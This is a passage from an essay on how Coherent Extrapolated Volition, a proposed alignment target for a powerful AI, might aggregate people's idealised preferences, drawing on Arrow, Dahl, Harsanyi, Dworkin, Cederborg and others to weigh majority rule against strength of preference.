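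Discussion may help to produce this pattern by getting people to agree on what a question is about, even if they don't agree on the answer. The encyclopedia reports that this idea is consistent with experiments using deliberative polls, which ask people for their preferences before and after an organised discussion, but says more evidence is needed. If CEV's extrapolation includes people "growing up farther together", they will have discussed a great deal, so majority rule might work better on extrapolated volitions than on ordinary preferences. But wiser people might also notice more sides to a question, which would make it harder to fit everyone onto one line.

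Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the difficulty extends beyond majority rule. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, and he set five conditions. The rule should work for any set of individual rankings. The group's ranking should be complete and free of cycles. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's order of two options should depend only on how people order those two. And there should be no dictator, whose preferences always win. Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all of them except the requirement for a complete ranking without cycles.

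The Borda count avoids cycles by giving points for each place in a person's ranking. With four options, a first choice gets four points, a second choice three, and so on. This can look like a rough measure of strength of preference, since an option loses more points for being ranked last than for being ranked second. The Borda count breaks Arrow's demand that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how each person orders those two. In the encyclopedia's example with fifteen voters, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter who already preferred x to z then moves x from second place to first and z from third to last. Exactly the same people prefer x to z as before, but x now wins by 52 to 51.

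Some political scientists, notably William Riker, took Arrow's theorem as evidence against the idea that elections reveal the will of the people. The economist Amartya Sen instead thought it showed that rankings contain too little information for good social decisions. Arrow used only rankings because he believed that comparing one person's utility with another's is meaningless. CEV is meant to take into account how strongly people feel, so Arrow's theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

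Strength of preference could break the tie among Maya, Tom and Lucy. Suppose each person's first choice scores 1 and their third scores 0. Maya likes the ring nearly as much as the moon and gives it 0.9, while Tom and Lucy give their second choices only 0.1. The ring then scores 1.9 in total and the other two options score 1.1 each. But adding the scores assumes that a point on Maya's scale is worth the same as a point on Tom's, which Arrow denied.

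### Equal say

Many defenders of majority rule value it more for what it expresses than for its mathematical properties. In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Robert Dahl (1989) starts from the idea that people have equal intrinsic worth, so a government owes equal consideration to everyone's interests. He adds a presumption of personal autonomy, that adults are normally the best judges of their own interests. If both premises are right, adults should have an equal say, because nobody else has a good claim to speak for them.

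The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), puts more emphasis on sincere disagreement. People differ about justice but still need common laws, and he argues that majority decision respects them by giving every opinion equal weight without requiring anybody to pretend to agree. Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), argues that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Everyone's judgement tends to be biased towards their own interests and background, so we can't expect people to trust somebody else's private calculation of what equality requires, but anyone can see that they and their neighbour have one vote each.

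If an AI extrapolated everyone's volition and counted each one once, it would give people equal consideration. This is valuable, and most governments in history haven't managed it. But people can receive equal consideration without having a say, as small children can from a good parent.

Suppose a woman has spent her life campaigning for laws based on her religion. The AI predicts that with more knowledge and more time to think, she would leave the religion, so it counts her volition against those laws, with the same weight as everyone else's. Waldron's argument doesn't seem to justify this, because it concerns the opinions people actually hold and defend. Christiano's doesn't seem to either, because she has no way to see that the AI is treating her as an equal rather than ignoring her.

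Dahl's presumption of autonomy is harder to apply. Yudkowsky lets Fred decide which of his own desires the extrapolation should count, so Fred is still in some sense the judge of his own good. But the real Fred may never have considered which desires should count, and the AI has to predict his answer to that question too.

### A good chance of winning

Another defence of majority rule does not appeal to respect. It concerns someone who must choose a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on or which side they will take. Douglas Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a community should have to agree before it imposes a policy on everyone. Michael Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a Theorem on Majority Rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule is the unique best choice for someone who wants decisions to match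 their preferences as often as possible.

We can check this with three people, each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal regardless of what the other two think. Under majority rule, you lose only when both of the others are against you, which happens a quarter of the time, so you get your way 75% of the time. If proposals need unanimous support, you always win when you are opposed, but you need both of the others to agree when you are in favour. Your overall chance is then 62.5%. If one person decides everything and you are as likely as anyone to be that person, your chance is about 67%.

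This defence should be the least affected by the fact that nobody votes. If you only want the group to do what you prefer, it doesn't matter whether you filled in a ballot or an AI correctly worked out what you would want.

But the Rae-Taylor result assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the encyclopedia, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey generalised it to cases where the stakes vary, and found that total utility is highest when votes are weighted in proportion to how much each person stands to gain or lose. Treating the stakes as equal is a sensible default at an ordinary election, because ballots don't record them and voters would be tempted to exaggerate if they did. But an AI that understands people well enough to extrapolate their volitions would presumably also know something about how much they care, so it would need another reason to ignore that information.

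The 75% figure also depends on people's preferences being independent. Suppose the same 51% of a population always vote together against the other 49%. Majority rule still satisfies as many people as possible in each vote, but the 49% never win. If you didn't know which group you would be in, you might still choose majority rule for the 51% chance of always winning. You would probably hesitate if losing could be much worse than winning is good.

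### A better chance of being right

Condorcet also defended majority rule as a way to find the truth. His jury theorem concerns questions with a correct answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Suppose each of three jurors is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single juror. With 101 such jurors this rises to about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the jury grows.

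The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than a single juror when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and larger juries do even worse. We might expect idealisation to help, because people who know more and think more carefully should be right more often.

However, voting may add little after extrapolation. Fred and his friend don't need to vote on which box contains the diamond once they both know. If extrapolation gives everyone the relevant facts, disagreements about those facts should mostly disappear, and those that remain will tend to be about values. It is controversial whether questions about values have correct answers for a majority to find. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of what we should care about for us to discover.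 He expects that humanity will have to settle the matter "by making the decision", and the jury theorem doesn't apply to a decision that isn't an attempt to discover something.

Even if there are moral facts, the extrapolated jurors would still have trouble meeting the independence condition, because jurors who all rely on the same evidence can all be misled by it. The encyclopedia describes later work showing that, under realistic assumptions, even an enormous jury may be no more reliable than its shared evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the evidence is misleading, adding jurors can't push the chance of a correct verdict above 90%.

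The same AI would produce all eight billion extrapolated volitions, using the same facts and the same theory of how people change their minds. If the AI were wrong about how humans respond to moral arguments, every volition would reflect that error. A majority might then look overwhelming but provide hardly more evidence than a single extrapolation. Letting people "grow up together" adds to the problem, since they would also influence one another.

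Independent errors would still tend to cancel out. If the AI misreads a few people in one direction and a similar number in the other, the majority result may still be correct. This helps protect against small random mistakes in the extrapolation, but not against the systematic ones we should worry about most.

### Changing course

Majority rule also lets people correct their mistakes. Voters can remove a government, and one narrow majority can repeal a law that another passed a few years earlier. This gives the losing side a reason to accept defeat, as long as it has a realistic hope of winning next time.

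Instead of elections, CEV relies on foresight. Yudkowsky wants the AI to search for consequences that people will regret, and he writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If this worked, it would be much better than an election, which can only punish a government after the damage is done. But the AI would be checking one of its forecasts against another, and if it has misunderstood what people value, it will probably misjudge what they will regret as well. Elections are useful partly because they often surprise governments.

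Yudkowsky says the rules should also change if people actually scream. He doesn't say how many people would have to scream, or how the AI should distinguish a scream that should change the rules from the kind of protest it is supposed to disregard when extrapolating.

The eventual move to direct voting would give people's actual choices a larger role. Even at the start, your immediate decision has some weight in your extrapolated volition, though a future self who would be horrified by it may outweigh it. As you become wiser, you make fewer decisions that would horrify that future self, so your own vote counts for more. Yudkowsky calls this an "intrinsic switchover to a direct voting system". He likes that it needs no special rule and that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god.

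One difficulty is that the ideal may change as Fred learns. Once he has learned everything included in today's extrapolation, the AI can imagine a Fred who knows still more, and the two may disagree again. The gap between them will close only if further wisdom changes Fred's mind less and less. That is plausible for many questions, but Yudkowsky doesn't show that it holds in general. The switchover also has no set date and no vote of its own, so the people waiting for it would depend on the AI to judge when they were ready.

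The democratic objection would remain even if votes could be predicted perfectly. Suppose a town council buys a machine that predicts exactly how every resident would vote, cancels all future elections and does what the voters would have told it to do. Many people would still feel that the residents had stopped governing themselves. The residents no longer have to listen to their neighbours, make up their minds or take responsibility for the result, which are all part of self-government. An accurate prediction that I will make a promise doesn't commit me to anything, and it isn't obvious that a prediction of my vote authorises anyone to act.

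Fred's friend doesn't need this sort of authority to hand over box B, because Fred has already decided he wants the diamond and leaves only the means to his friend. In politics, people often disagree about the ends themselves. Yudkowsky lets Fred's protest overrule a human helper but not necessarily a superhuman one, which would presumably extrapolate much more reliably. But reliability only addresses the worry that the prediction might be wrong, and the residents of the town were objecting to a prediction that was right.

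Yudkowsky's best reply is to ask how Americans in 1800 would have felt about the America of 2000. He suggests that even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. If Americans in 1800 could have voted on our society, they might well have rejected it, and most of the people with the most to gain would have been excluded from the vote. So it can't always be wrong to set aside what people would vote for now. This seems right, but the people of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries changed their society by arguing, campaigning, fighting and voting. A democrat can be glad of those changes and still think it mattered that people made them themselves.

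Some proposals fall between ordinary majority voting and CEV. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, wants to keep elections in which everyone can vote, but pass the results through a statistical model of what the public would have preferred if better informed. For example, if informed nurses support a health policy much more often than other nurses with similar backgrounds, the model could raise the estimate for nurses as a whole. People would still take part, but the government might do something that most of them voted against. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a digital proxy that learns a person's political views and votes on their behalf on every issue. The proxy corrects much less than CEV does, since it starts from views the person already has. Even so, the article warns against letting such tools erode our democratic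 instincts.

The objection is more serious for a lasting form of government than for a starting procedure. If CEV ran once and then gave way to self-government, people might reasonably forgive the lack of an election at the beginning. They would have less reason to forgive it if the first decision fixed everything important afterwards.

### A majority that barely cares

So far we have assumed that the majority doesn't want anything terrible. Thomas Cederborg (2025) drops this assumption in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. He imagines an AI that works out what billions of extrapolated people want and then follows the *Condorcet criterion*, so if some option would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, the AI must choose it. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible.

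The same 51% prefer the maximum harm to any alternative, such as leaving the 49% alone or hurting them a little, so it wins every one-on-one vote and the AI has to carry it out. This is true even if the majority would hardly notice not getting its way and the minority has everything to lose. The result is the same if the AI can choose among lotteries over outcomes, as in a version of the criterion by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, because the majority's favourite lottery gives the harmful outcome for certain.

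A rule that weighs strength gives a very different result. In the toy formula, if each of the 51% has a strength of 0.01, each of the 49% has a strength of 100, and nobody is muddled, the scores are 0.0051 for the harm and 49 against it. At equal clarity, the minority would tie if its members cared just roughly 4% more than the majority, even without counting opposition double. This example is probably the clearest case for letting strength count, provided we can compare strengths between people at all.

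Idealisation might remove the cruel wish before anyone counts votes. Yudkowsky would expect this if the majority wished to be kinder than it is, and Harsanyi would refuse to count malice in any case. But Cederborg's case concerns the wishes that remain after extrapolation. If the 49%'s safety relies only on a prediction that nobody will want to hurt them, the rule for combining preferences doesn't protect them.

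Real majorities often mildly dislike some minority without trying to make its members suffer as much as possible. Cederborg's explanation is that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without losses or risk. People who barely care about a policy won't vote for it if it would lead to civil war. A powerful AI could remove that risk, because it doesn't need the minority's taxes, labour or obedience, and resistance would be useless.

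Political scientists have long known that majority rule relies on restraints of this sort. Arend Lijphart (1991), in *Majority rule in theory and practice*, lists three kinds, taken from Dahl: people's consciences, social checks and balances, and legal or constitutional limits. Cederborg's case assumes that conscience has failed, and the AI's power removes the social checks. A constitution could still help, but only if a bare majority can't change it, since a majority can remove any limits it has set for itself. An AI bound by such a constitution no longer satisfies the Condorcet criterion.

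Lijphart also shows how seldom countries have tried majority rule without such limits. Of the 25 democratic systems he compared, only New Zealand and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom were clearly majoritarian. Even New Zealand reserved some parliamentary districts for the Maori minority. Twenty-one of the 25 had a written constitution protected by judicial review, a special majority for amendments, or both. So established democracies have mostly earned their good record with limits on the majority, and that record gives us little evidence about how an AI would behave if it simply did what 51% of people wanted.

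The case also depends on the majority being united on everything, so that the minority cannot win over any of its members. Suppose that 2% of the population belong to the majority but care more about low taxes than about hurting anybody. The minority could offer to support their tax policy if they vote against the harm, and together they would make up 51%. The rest of the old majority might then make a better offer, and the group could end up in a cycle like Maya, Tom and Lucy. Cycles make majority rule unpredictable, but they also mean that a minority may have something to bargain with.

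Cederborg considers restoring some of the missing risk by having people's representatives negotiate as if a random draw will settle any vote, so that the 49% might end up deciding everything. A majority with only a mild wish to hurt the 49% would quickly agree not to. But he argues that this arrangement also rewards threats, because the more harm someone wants to do to others, the more those others will concede to stop that person from winning the draw.

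## When should a strong and consistent minority outweigh a mild majority?

Hardly anyone would let 51% of a population torment the other 49% for a mild pleasure. Most conflicts between a mild majority and a strong minority are harder to judge, because the majority means no harm and wants something reasonable. Political scientists call this the *intensity problem*, and idealising people's preferences doesn't remove it.

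### Mr Smith's evening

The best-known treatment of the problem is Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), which compares several ways opinions might be distributed in a population. If most people's views are similar, a majority can usually find a policy that most citizens will accept. If two equal groups strongly want opposite things, democracy may not survive, as in the American Civil War. Dahl also considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another. He thought that even people who normally accept majority rule might find it intolerable in that case.

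Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on Dahl's book, quotes his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". According to the notes, he thought that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the Senate solves it. Wyoming has as many senators as California, so people in Wyoming have extra power even on questions they barely care about, and a passionate minority in California gets no help. A minority veto would have the same defect, because a minority that hardly cares could use it as easily as one that cares a great deal.

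Dahl put more trust in shared values and ordinary political activity. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, describes Dahl's early picture of democracy as one in which organised minorities bargain while most citizens pay little attention. Dahl assumed that people who care more will do more, and so have more influence on decisions. Dag Anckar, in *Intensitet och antecipation* (1992), finds this reasonable but unconvincing, because groups differ so much in resources and access that activity is only a weak guide to how strongly people feel.

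Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, start with a small case in which two couples, the Joneses and the Smiths, are deciding what to do after dinner. They could play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music on the radio, or sit and chat. Three of them don't much care, but Mr Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon while working, and cares enormously about just sitting and chatting. According to Kendall and Carey, some theorists would find this case easy and let Mr Smith have his way, even if the other three agreed on something else, because it is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel.

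Fairness and avoiding quarrels can favour different people, though. Suppose Mr Smith would put up with bridge graciously, while Mrs Jones, who cares much less about the choice of game, sulks for a week whenever she doesn't get her way. To keep the peace, we should give in to Mrs Jones. Kendall and Carey complain that Dahl gives no ethical reason for departing from majority rule and appeals to stability instead. Douglas N. Morgan, another critic of the book, accuses Dahl of refusing to engage with the ethical issues.

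Kendall and Carey don't think strong preferences should get "the green light just because they are intense". They think a political system can at most help groups predict correctly how strongly others will react, so that nobody blunders into a conflict. They give the American system an A+ by this standard even for the years before the Civil War, because Senator John C. Calhoun predicted disunion in 1850. This seems a strange sort of success. An AI that extrapolated everyone's volition would predict reactions far better than Calhoun could, but two sides that understand each other perfectly may still need to know who should give way.

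They add that a system which fails to get people to cooperate is unstable and defeats its own purposes. This gives an ordinary government a good reason to listen to a determined minority, but a very powerful AI could do without its cooperation. If strength of preference should still count under such an AI, we need a moral reason.

### Adding up strengths

The simplest way to take strength into account is to add it up. Let the larger side have *N* people with an average strength of *S*, and the smaller side *n* people with an average strength of *s*. If a unit of strength means the same for everybody, which is a big assumption, the smaller side prevails when

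*n* × *s* > *N* × *S*, which means *s* / *S* > *N* / *n*

So the minority's average strength of preference has to be greater than the majority's by a factor of more than the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. With 60 people against 40, that ratio is 1.5. With 80 against 20 it is 4, and one person against 99 has to care more than 99 times as much as the average opponent.

Anckar gives four made-up cases. If the majority gets its way, each member of the majority gains the amount shown, and each member of the minority loses the amount shown.

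| Majority | Minority | Total gain for every ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, strength 30 | 30%, strength 30 | +120 |
| 60%, strength 20 | 40%, strength 30 | 0 |
| 55%, strength 5 | 45%, strength 5 | +5 |
| 60%, strength 10 | 40%, strength 20 | −20 |

A 60% majority and a 40% minority balance exactly when the minority cares one and a half times as much. The bottom row is the only case where people would do better overall if the minority decided.

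Kendall and Carey point out that the conflict is often between two or more passionate minorities, with the majority indifferent, rather than between a majority and a minority. If we add up strengths of preference, the minorities decide the outcome because the majority contributes almost nothing to the total, whereas if we count heads, the majority's faint preferences decide it.

In *Majority Rule Revisited*, George Carey (1972) imagines five shipwrecked men on a raft with food and water for five days, who must sail either north or south. If they are equally knowledgeable and have the same amount to lose, a majority vote seems fair. But if one is 75 and in very poor health and another is a vigorous 21, Carey wonders whether the younger man's vote should count for more. He argues that nearly every real policy affects people unequally, and suspects defenders of majority rule of assuming that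 the people most affected "will divide in the same proportion as the majority".

Carey calls this assumption gratuitous, but in a large population it only has to be roughly true for majority rule to give the same answer as adding strengths. Suppose 6,000 people in a town favour a proposal and 4,000 oppose it, and a coin toss gives each person a strength of either 1 or 5, whichever side they are on. Both sides will average very close to 3, so the majority will have about 18,000 units of strength and the minority about 12,000, with practically no chance of the minority exceeding the majority's total. In a group of five people split three to two, luck matters much more, and the two would outscore the three about 19% of the time.

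In large groups, majority rule and weighing by strength of preference usually agree unless one side tends to have stronger preferences than the other. This happens when the harm falls mostly on one side, as with a new runway that saves many travellers ten minutes and keeps a few thousand residents awake at night. It can also happen because one side understands its position better. Anckar borrows a case from Peter Jones in which a decision will affect two people equally, but only one of them realises it and has a strong preference. If we weigh preferences, that person should get their way, but if we weigh interests, both should count the same. Idealisation should help in Jones's case, because the other person would then know what is at stake, but it won't make the travellers care about the runway as much as the residents do.

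### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding isn't the only way to respond to strength. We could look only at whoever stands to lose most, for example. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi proved that three conditions, each of which looks fairly modest, leave no alternative to some kind of adding. They concern choices among lotteries:

- *Individual rationality*: each person's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected utility, so the lottery method gives everyone a cardinal utility.
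- *Social rationality*: the preferences we adopt on behalf of the group obey the same axioms.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too.

The proof is easiest to follow with two people, Anna and Ben. If two lotteries give each of them the same expected utility, both are indifferent between the lotteries, so by Pareto indifference the group is too. A lottery's value to the group therefore depends only on Anna's and Ben's expected utilities. Let *W*(*a*, *b*) be that value when Anna expects *a* and Ben expects *b*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0, *W*(1, 0) = *p* and *W*(0, 1) = *q*.

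Now toss a coin. On heads Anna gets 1 and Ben gets 0, and on tails they get the reverse. By social rationality, the toss is worth the average of its two results, or ½*p* + ½*q*. But Anna and Ben each expect ½ from it, so Pareto indifference requires any other way of giving them ½ each to be worth the same amount. By repeating the argument with other odds, we get

*W*(*a*, *b*) = *p* × *a* + *q* × *b*

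With more people, the result is still a sum in which each person's utility has its own fixed weight. If we also require the group to prefer an option whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, all the weights must be positive.

A rule based only on the worst-off person fails the test. Both results of the coin toss score 0, since somebody always gets nothing, so the toss must also score 0. But giving each person ½ for certain scores ½, even though Anna and Ben don't mind whether they get that or the toss.

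Majority rule also fails, in a way that I think helps its critics more than anything in Dahl. Three neighbours each own a tree that slightly spoils the view for the other two. Felling a tree would benefit each of the other two by 1 and harm its owner by 10. Any of the three trees would be felled by a vote of two to one. Suppose the neighbours draw lots to decide which tree goes. Before the draw, each expects (1 + 1 − 10) / 3, or about −2.7, so all three would rather leave the trees alone. Majority rule therefore approves every possible result of a draw that all three neighbours reject. Adding up the strengths of their preferences gives each felling a score of −8, so the trees stay.

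Harsanyi's conditions may suit idealised people better than ordinary ones. Two duellists may agree to fight because each is sure he will win, but their agreement would be an odd reason to hold the duel. Harsanyi avoids this problem by using lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. Real voters seldom agree about the odds, but idealised people with the same information might.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose apple juice is worth 0.2 more than orange to Anna and 0.6 less to Ben. With equal weights, orange wins. If Anna's weight is four times Ben's, apple wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Both weightings satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, and so would one that gave Ben a weight of one millionth. Even "equal weights" is ambiguous, because we can multiply all of Ben's utilities by ten, divide his weight by ten, and get the same decisions. Before we can say that 40 people need to care 1.5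 times as much as 60, we need a common scale for their preferences, which the theorem doesn't provide.

People have also challenged the condition of social rationality. It implies that if Anna and Ben need the same kidney and have equal weights, giving it to Anna is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) objected that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Many of us would agree, and Yudkowsky recommends a coin flip when two people want different juice. Anyone who thinks the flip makes the decision fairer, rather than just quicker, has to give up part of Harsanyi's argument.

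Amartya Sen raised a further objection in the 1970s, which John Weymark (1991) developed in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen Debate on Utilitarianism*. Utilitarians traditionally want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities represent preferences among lotteries, and nothing guarantees that they measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, because people are cautious about risking what they have. If we give Anna a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, the total well-being is 100 and the utilities add up to 10. If we give them 36 each, the total well-being is only 72, but the utilities add up to 12. Harsanyi's sum is therefore higher for the option with less well-being. Sen and Weymark conclude that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, even if we accept all its conditions.

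In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome explores the reply that we may have no clear idea of amounts of well-being apart from the trade-offs we would make in cases like these. If so, the utilities have no separate quantity to misrepresent. A defender of CEV could also reply that the proposal was only ever meant to weigh what people want. This reply works if strength means willingness to take risks, but less well if it means how intensely people feel, which is partly how Yudkowsky describes it, because the utilities being added may not measure that intensity.

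### Preference and urgency

Even if we could measure strength of preference perfectly, we might not want to base decisions on it. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon describes a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this preference gives the man as strong a claim to strangers' help with the monument as he would have to their help with getting food. Scanlon thinks that claims depend on how *urgent* an interest is, and that urgency doesn't simply follow the strength of the person's preferences.

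Suppose the builder's preference for a load of stone has a strength of 9, and his neighbour's preference for a month of proper meals has a strength of 6. If we can pay for only one and we choose by adding strengths, we buy the stone. Idealisation needn't change this, because the builder may know everything about nutrition and theology and still want his monument.

Utilitarians often reply that we're bad at telling how much strangers care, and that food nearly always matters more to people than monuments do. A policy of meeting urgent needs first will therefore do well by utilitarian standards. This is a good reason for governments to fund food before monuments. It applies much less to an AI that could read everybody's preferences accurately, since it wouldn't need the rule of thumb.

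A bolder utilitarian would accept the verdict. If the builder really would suffer more without his stone than his neighbour would without meals, perhaps we should buy the stone, and we resist because we can't quite believe he would. I suspect many people would still feed the neighbour. But then somebody has to decide which interests are urgent, and Yudkowsky designed CEV so that its programmers wouldn't write their own list of what matters. The programmers might not have to, because extrapolated people could choose a rule that puts urgent needs first, and the initial dynamic is supposed to allow this.

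Weak preferences can also mislead when people have little. Sen has argued that people who live with long deprivation often learn to want very little, because it hurts less. If we added up their current preferences, we would give them less than they deserve. Idealisation is most useful here, since a woman who learned what other lives were open to her might start to want one badly. But resignation can survive new information, just as the compulsive eater's craving did in the objection to Brandt.

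### Expensive tastes and monsters

Ronald Dworkin, in *What Is Equality? Part 1* (1981), describes Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes, such as for plovers' eggs and rare old claret, and then can't be as satisfied as other people unless he can indulge them. Dworkin was arguing against the view that everyone should be equally satisfied, which would require society to give Louis extra money. A rule that adds up strengths of preference may well do the opposite. If $100 would give a beer drinker 20 units of satisfaction and Louis 5, the rule would give the money to the beer drinker.

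Louis does better when there is no cheap substitute. Suppose a town owns one small barrel of old claret. Thirty people each have a preference of strength 1 for a glass, while Louis, who has trained himself to be miserable without the whole barrel, has a preference of strength 31 for all of it. Adding up the strengths gives Louis the barrel because he made himself need it. Utilitarians can reply that rewarding such tastes would encourage more of them, so a sensible policy should refuse. That seems right for a policy people know about in advance, but it gives us no reason to ignore tastes that people acquired before anyone had thought of extrapolating them.

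Robert Nozick raises a more extreme objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a *utility monster*, which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If eight billion people would each lose one unit and the monster would gain nine billion, adding up strengths of preference favours the monster.

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we can't really imagine a life millions of times more worth living than ours, so we shouldn't trust our reaction to the case. I think this reply greatly weakens the utility monster example, but the objection also works with a less extreme one. If some people feel everything twice as strongly as others, they will win every dispute against an equal number of calmer neighbours. We can easily imagine such people, and it isn't obvious that their neighbours should always give way.

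A natural response is to damp strength down, for instance by taking its square root. This makes monsters less powerful, but it has a surprising cost. Consider three people and three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rosa | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Jim | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

When a group compares options two at a time and takes the square root of what each person gains or loses, its preferences can form a circle even if each member's are consistent. In a move from A to B, Paul gains 1 and Rosa loses 0.81, whose square root is 0.9, so B wins by 1 to 0.9. In a move from B to C, Paul gains another 1 and Jim loses 0.81, so C wins by the same margin. But in a move straight from A to C, Paul gains 2, whose square root is only 1.41, while the square roots of Rosa's and Jim's losses add up to 1.8, so A beats C. The group therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Adding the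 numbers without taking square roots gives 1.62 for A, 1.81 for B and 2 for C, which avoids the circle.

So damping brings back cycles, one of the main defects of majority rule. Someone may still prefer occasional cycles to a utility monster, but they can't then keep all of Harsanyi's conditions.

### Preferences about other people

Adding up strengths of preference protected Cederborg's 49%, but it may not protect a minority of one. If 50,000 spectators in an arena would each mildly enjoy watching a prisoner die, with a strength of 1, and the prisoner wants to live with a strength of 10,000, the total favours the prisoner's death by five to one.

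Harsanyi would not count the crowd's pleasure. He based utilitarian ethics on good will towards other people, and he thought that the part of a person that harbours ill will should not count when we work out what is good for everyone. Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about one's own share, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people should get, and he objected to counting external preferences even when they are kind.

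Dworkin's reason is that counting external preferences gives some people more than their share of influence. In one of his examples, a town chooses between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 40 swimmers want the pool, 50 theatregoers want the theatre, and 20 admirers of swimmers support the pool, each with a strength of 1. The pool wins by 60 to 50. Without the admirers, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. Dworkin calls the first result a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits both from his own preference and from other people's wish for him to have the pool.

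One possible reply is that the admirers are people too, and each of them counts only once. The more serious difficulty is that excluding external preferences would remove much of what Yudkowsky hoped CEV would capture. He wanted a small group of animal-rights activists to be able to protect animals from everyone else, and their preference is entirely about how others fare. The exclusion would also remove Gandhi's love for everyone and a mother's hopes for her children.

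Harsanyi's narrower exclusion still counts the preferences of the activists and the mother, but it requires someone to decide what counts as malice. A widow who wants her husband's murderer imprisoned for life may want justice, revenge or both, and an AI that discards only the vengeful part of her wish is making a moral judgement on her behalf.

Some utilitarians would rather count everything and look harder for alternatives. If the spectators would enjoy watching actors almost as much, a real death might add only 0.1 for each of them. For 50,000 spectators that totals 5,000, which is less than the prisoner's 10,000, so he lives. This is a sensible reply, and a very powerful AI should be good at finding substitutes. But with 200,000 spectators the total would be 20,000, and the prisoner would die.

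### Why should consistency count?

CEV discounts muddled support, so a clear-headed minority has an advantage over a self-contradictory majority even when everyone cares equally. Some discount makes technical sense, because the person with circular pizza preferences has no utilities to add. No three numbers could represent her preferences, since her utility for onions would have to be higher than for pineapple, pineapple higher than mushrooms, and mushrooms higher than onions.

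Yudkowsky says that experiments in behavioural economics often produce circular preferences, for example by offering three items chosen so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. He thinks we could still help the person. We could give her whichever pizza she would pick from all three, find out which one she would enjoy most, or explain the circular preference and ask what she wants us to do about it. We could also let her choose her own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

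If a poisoned pizza is at 0 on her scale, and her confusion about toppings only moves them between 0.95 and 1, we can't say which topping she prefers overall, but we know almost exactly how much she wants to avoid the poison. It therefore seems right for CEV to count muddle only in the area of agreement.

Another reason to discount inconsistent preferences is that they are easy to manipulate. If a voter's answer depends on which pair of toppings she sees first, whoever arranges the menu controls her vote. If we counted her vote in full, we would partly be counting that person's wishes.

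It's less clear why muddle should reduce someone's weight when they have a preference on balance. Suppose the people who would grumble with or without a second moon would each gain 1 in pleasure from getting it and lose 0.5 in annoyance. Their net gain is 0.5, which already accounts for the grumbling. If we then multiply that by 0.5 because they are muddled, as the toy formula could lead us to do, we get 0.25 and have counted the same confusion against them twice.

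People can also be conflicted because a great deal is at stake. Suppose a company wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. The 100 villagers dread losing their homes and their parents' graves, but the compensation would pay for their children's education, and they would be indignant at either decision. On balance, each opposes the dam with a strength of 10. The company's 300 shareholders favour it mildly and quite consistently, each with a strength of 1. If we add up these strengths, the villagers win 1,000 to 300. If we assign the villagers a muddle of 0.8 and discount their total accordingly, they lose 200 to 300. Most of us would see the villagers' anguish as a reason to treat their case with more care.

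Yudkowsky would probably say that extrapolation should resolve much of this anguish, and that an AI should leave options open where extrapolation doesn't. Here, that means not flooding the valley yet. This seems a better response to conflicted people than giving their votes less weight, though it isn't available when waiting is one of the options in dispute.

### Strong feelings and settled views

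Yudkowsky's two signs of support, stronger emotions and more settled philosophy, can conflict within one person. Kendall and Carey describe a man with his monthly pay in his hand who wishes above everything to disappear and start a new life. He goes home to his wife and five children anyway, out of duty. Kendall and Carey insist that it distorts ordinary language to say he "prefers" to go home. He wants to leave if we measure his strength of preference by emotion, but to stay if we measure it by his settled view of how to live.

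The third idealising condition may help, since it concerns what he would want if he were more the person he wished to be. He presumably wishes to be someone who does his duty, and perhaps does it happily. But he could also wish he had the courage to leave.

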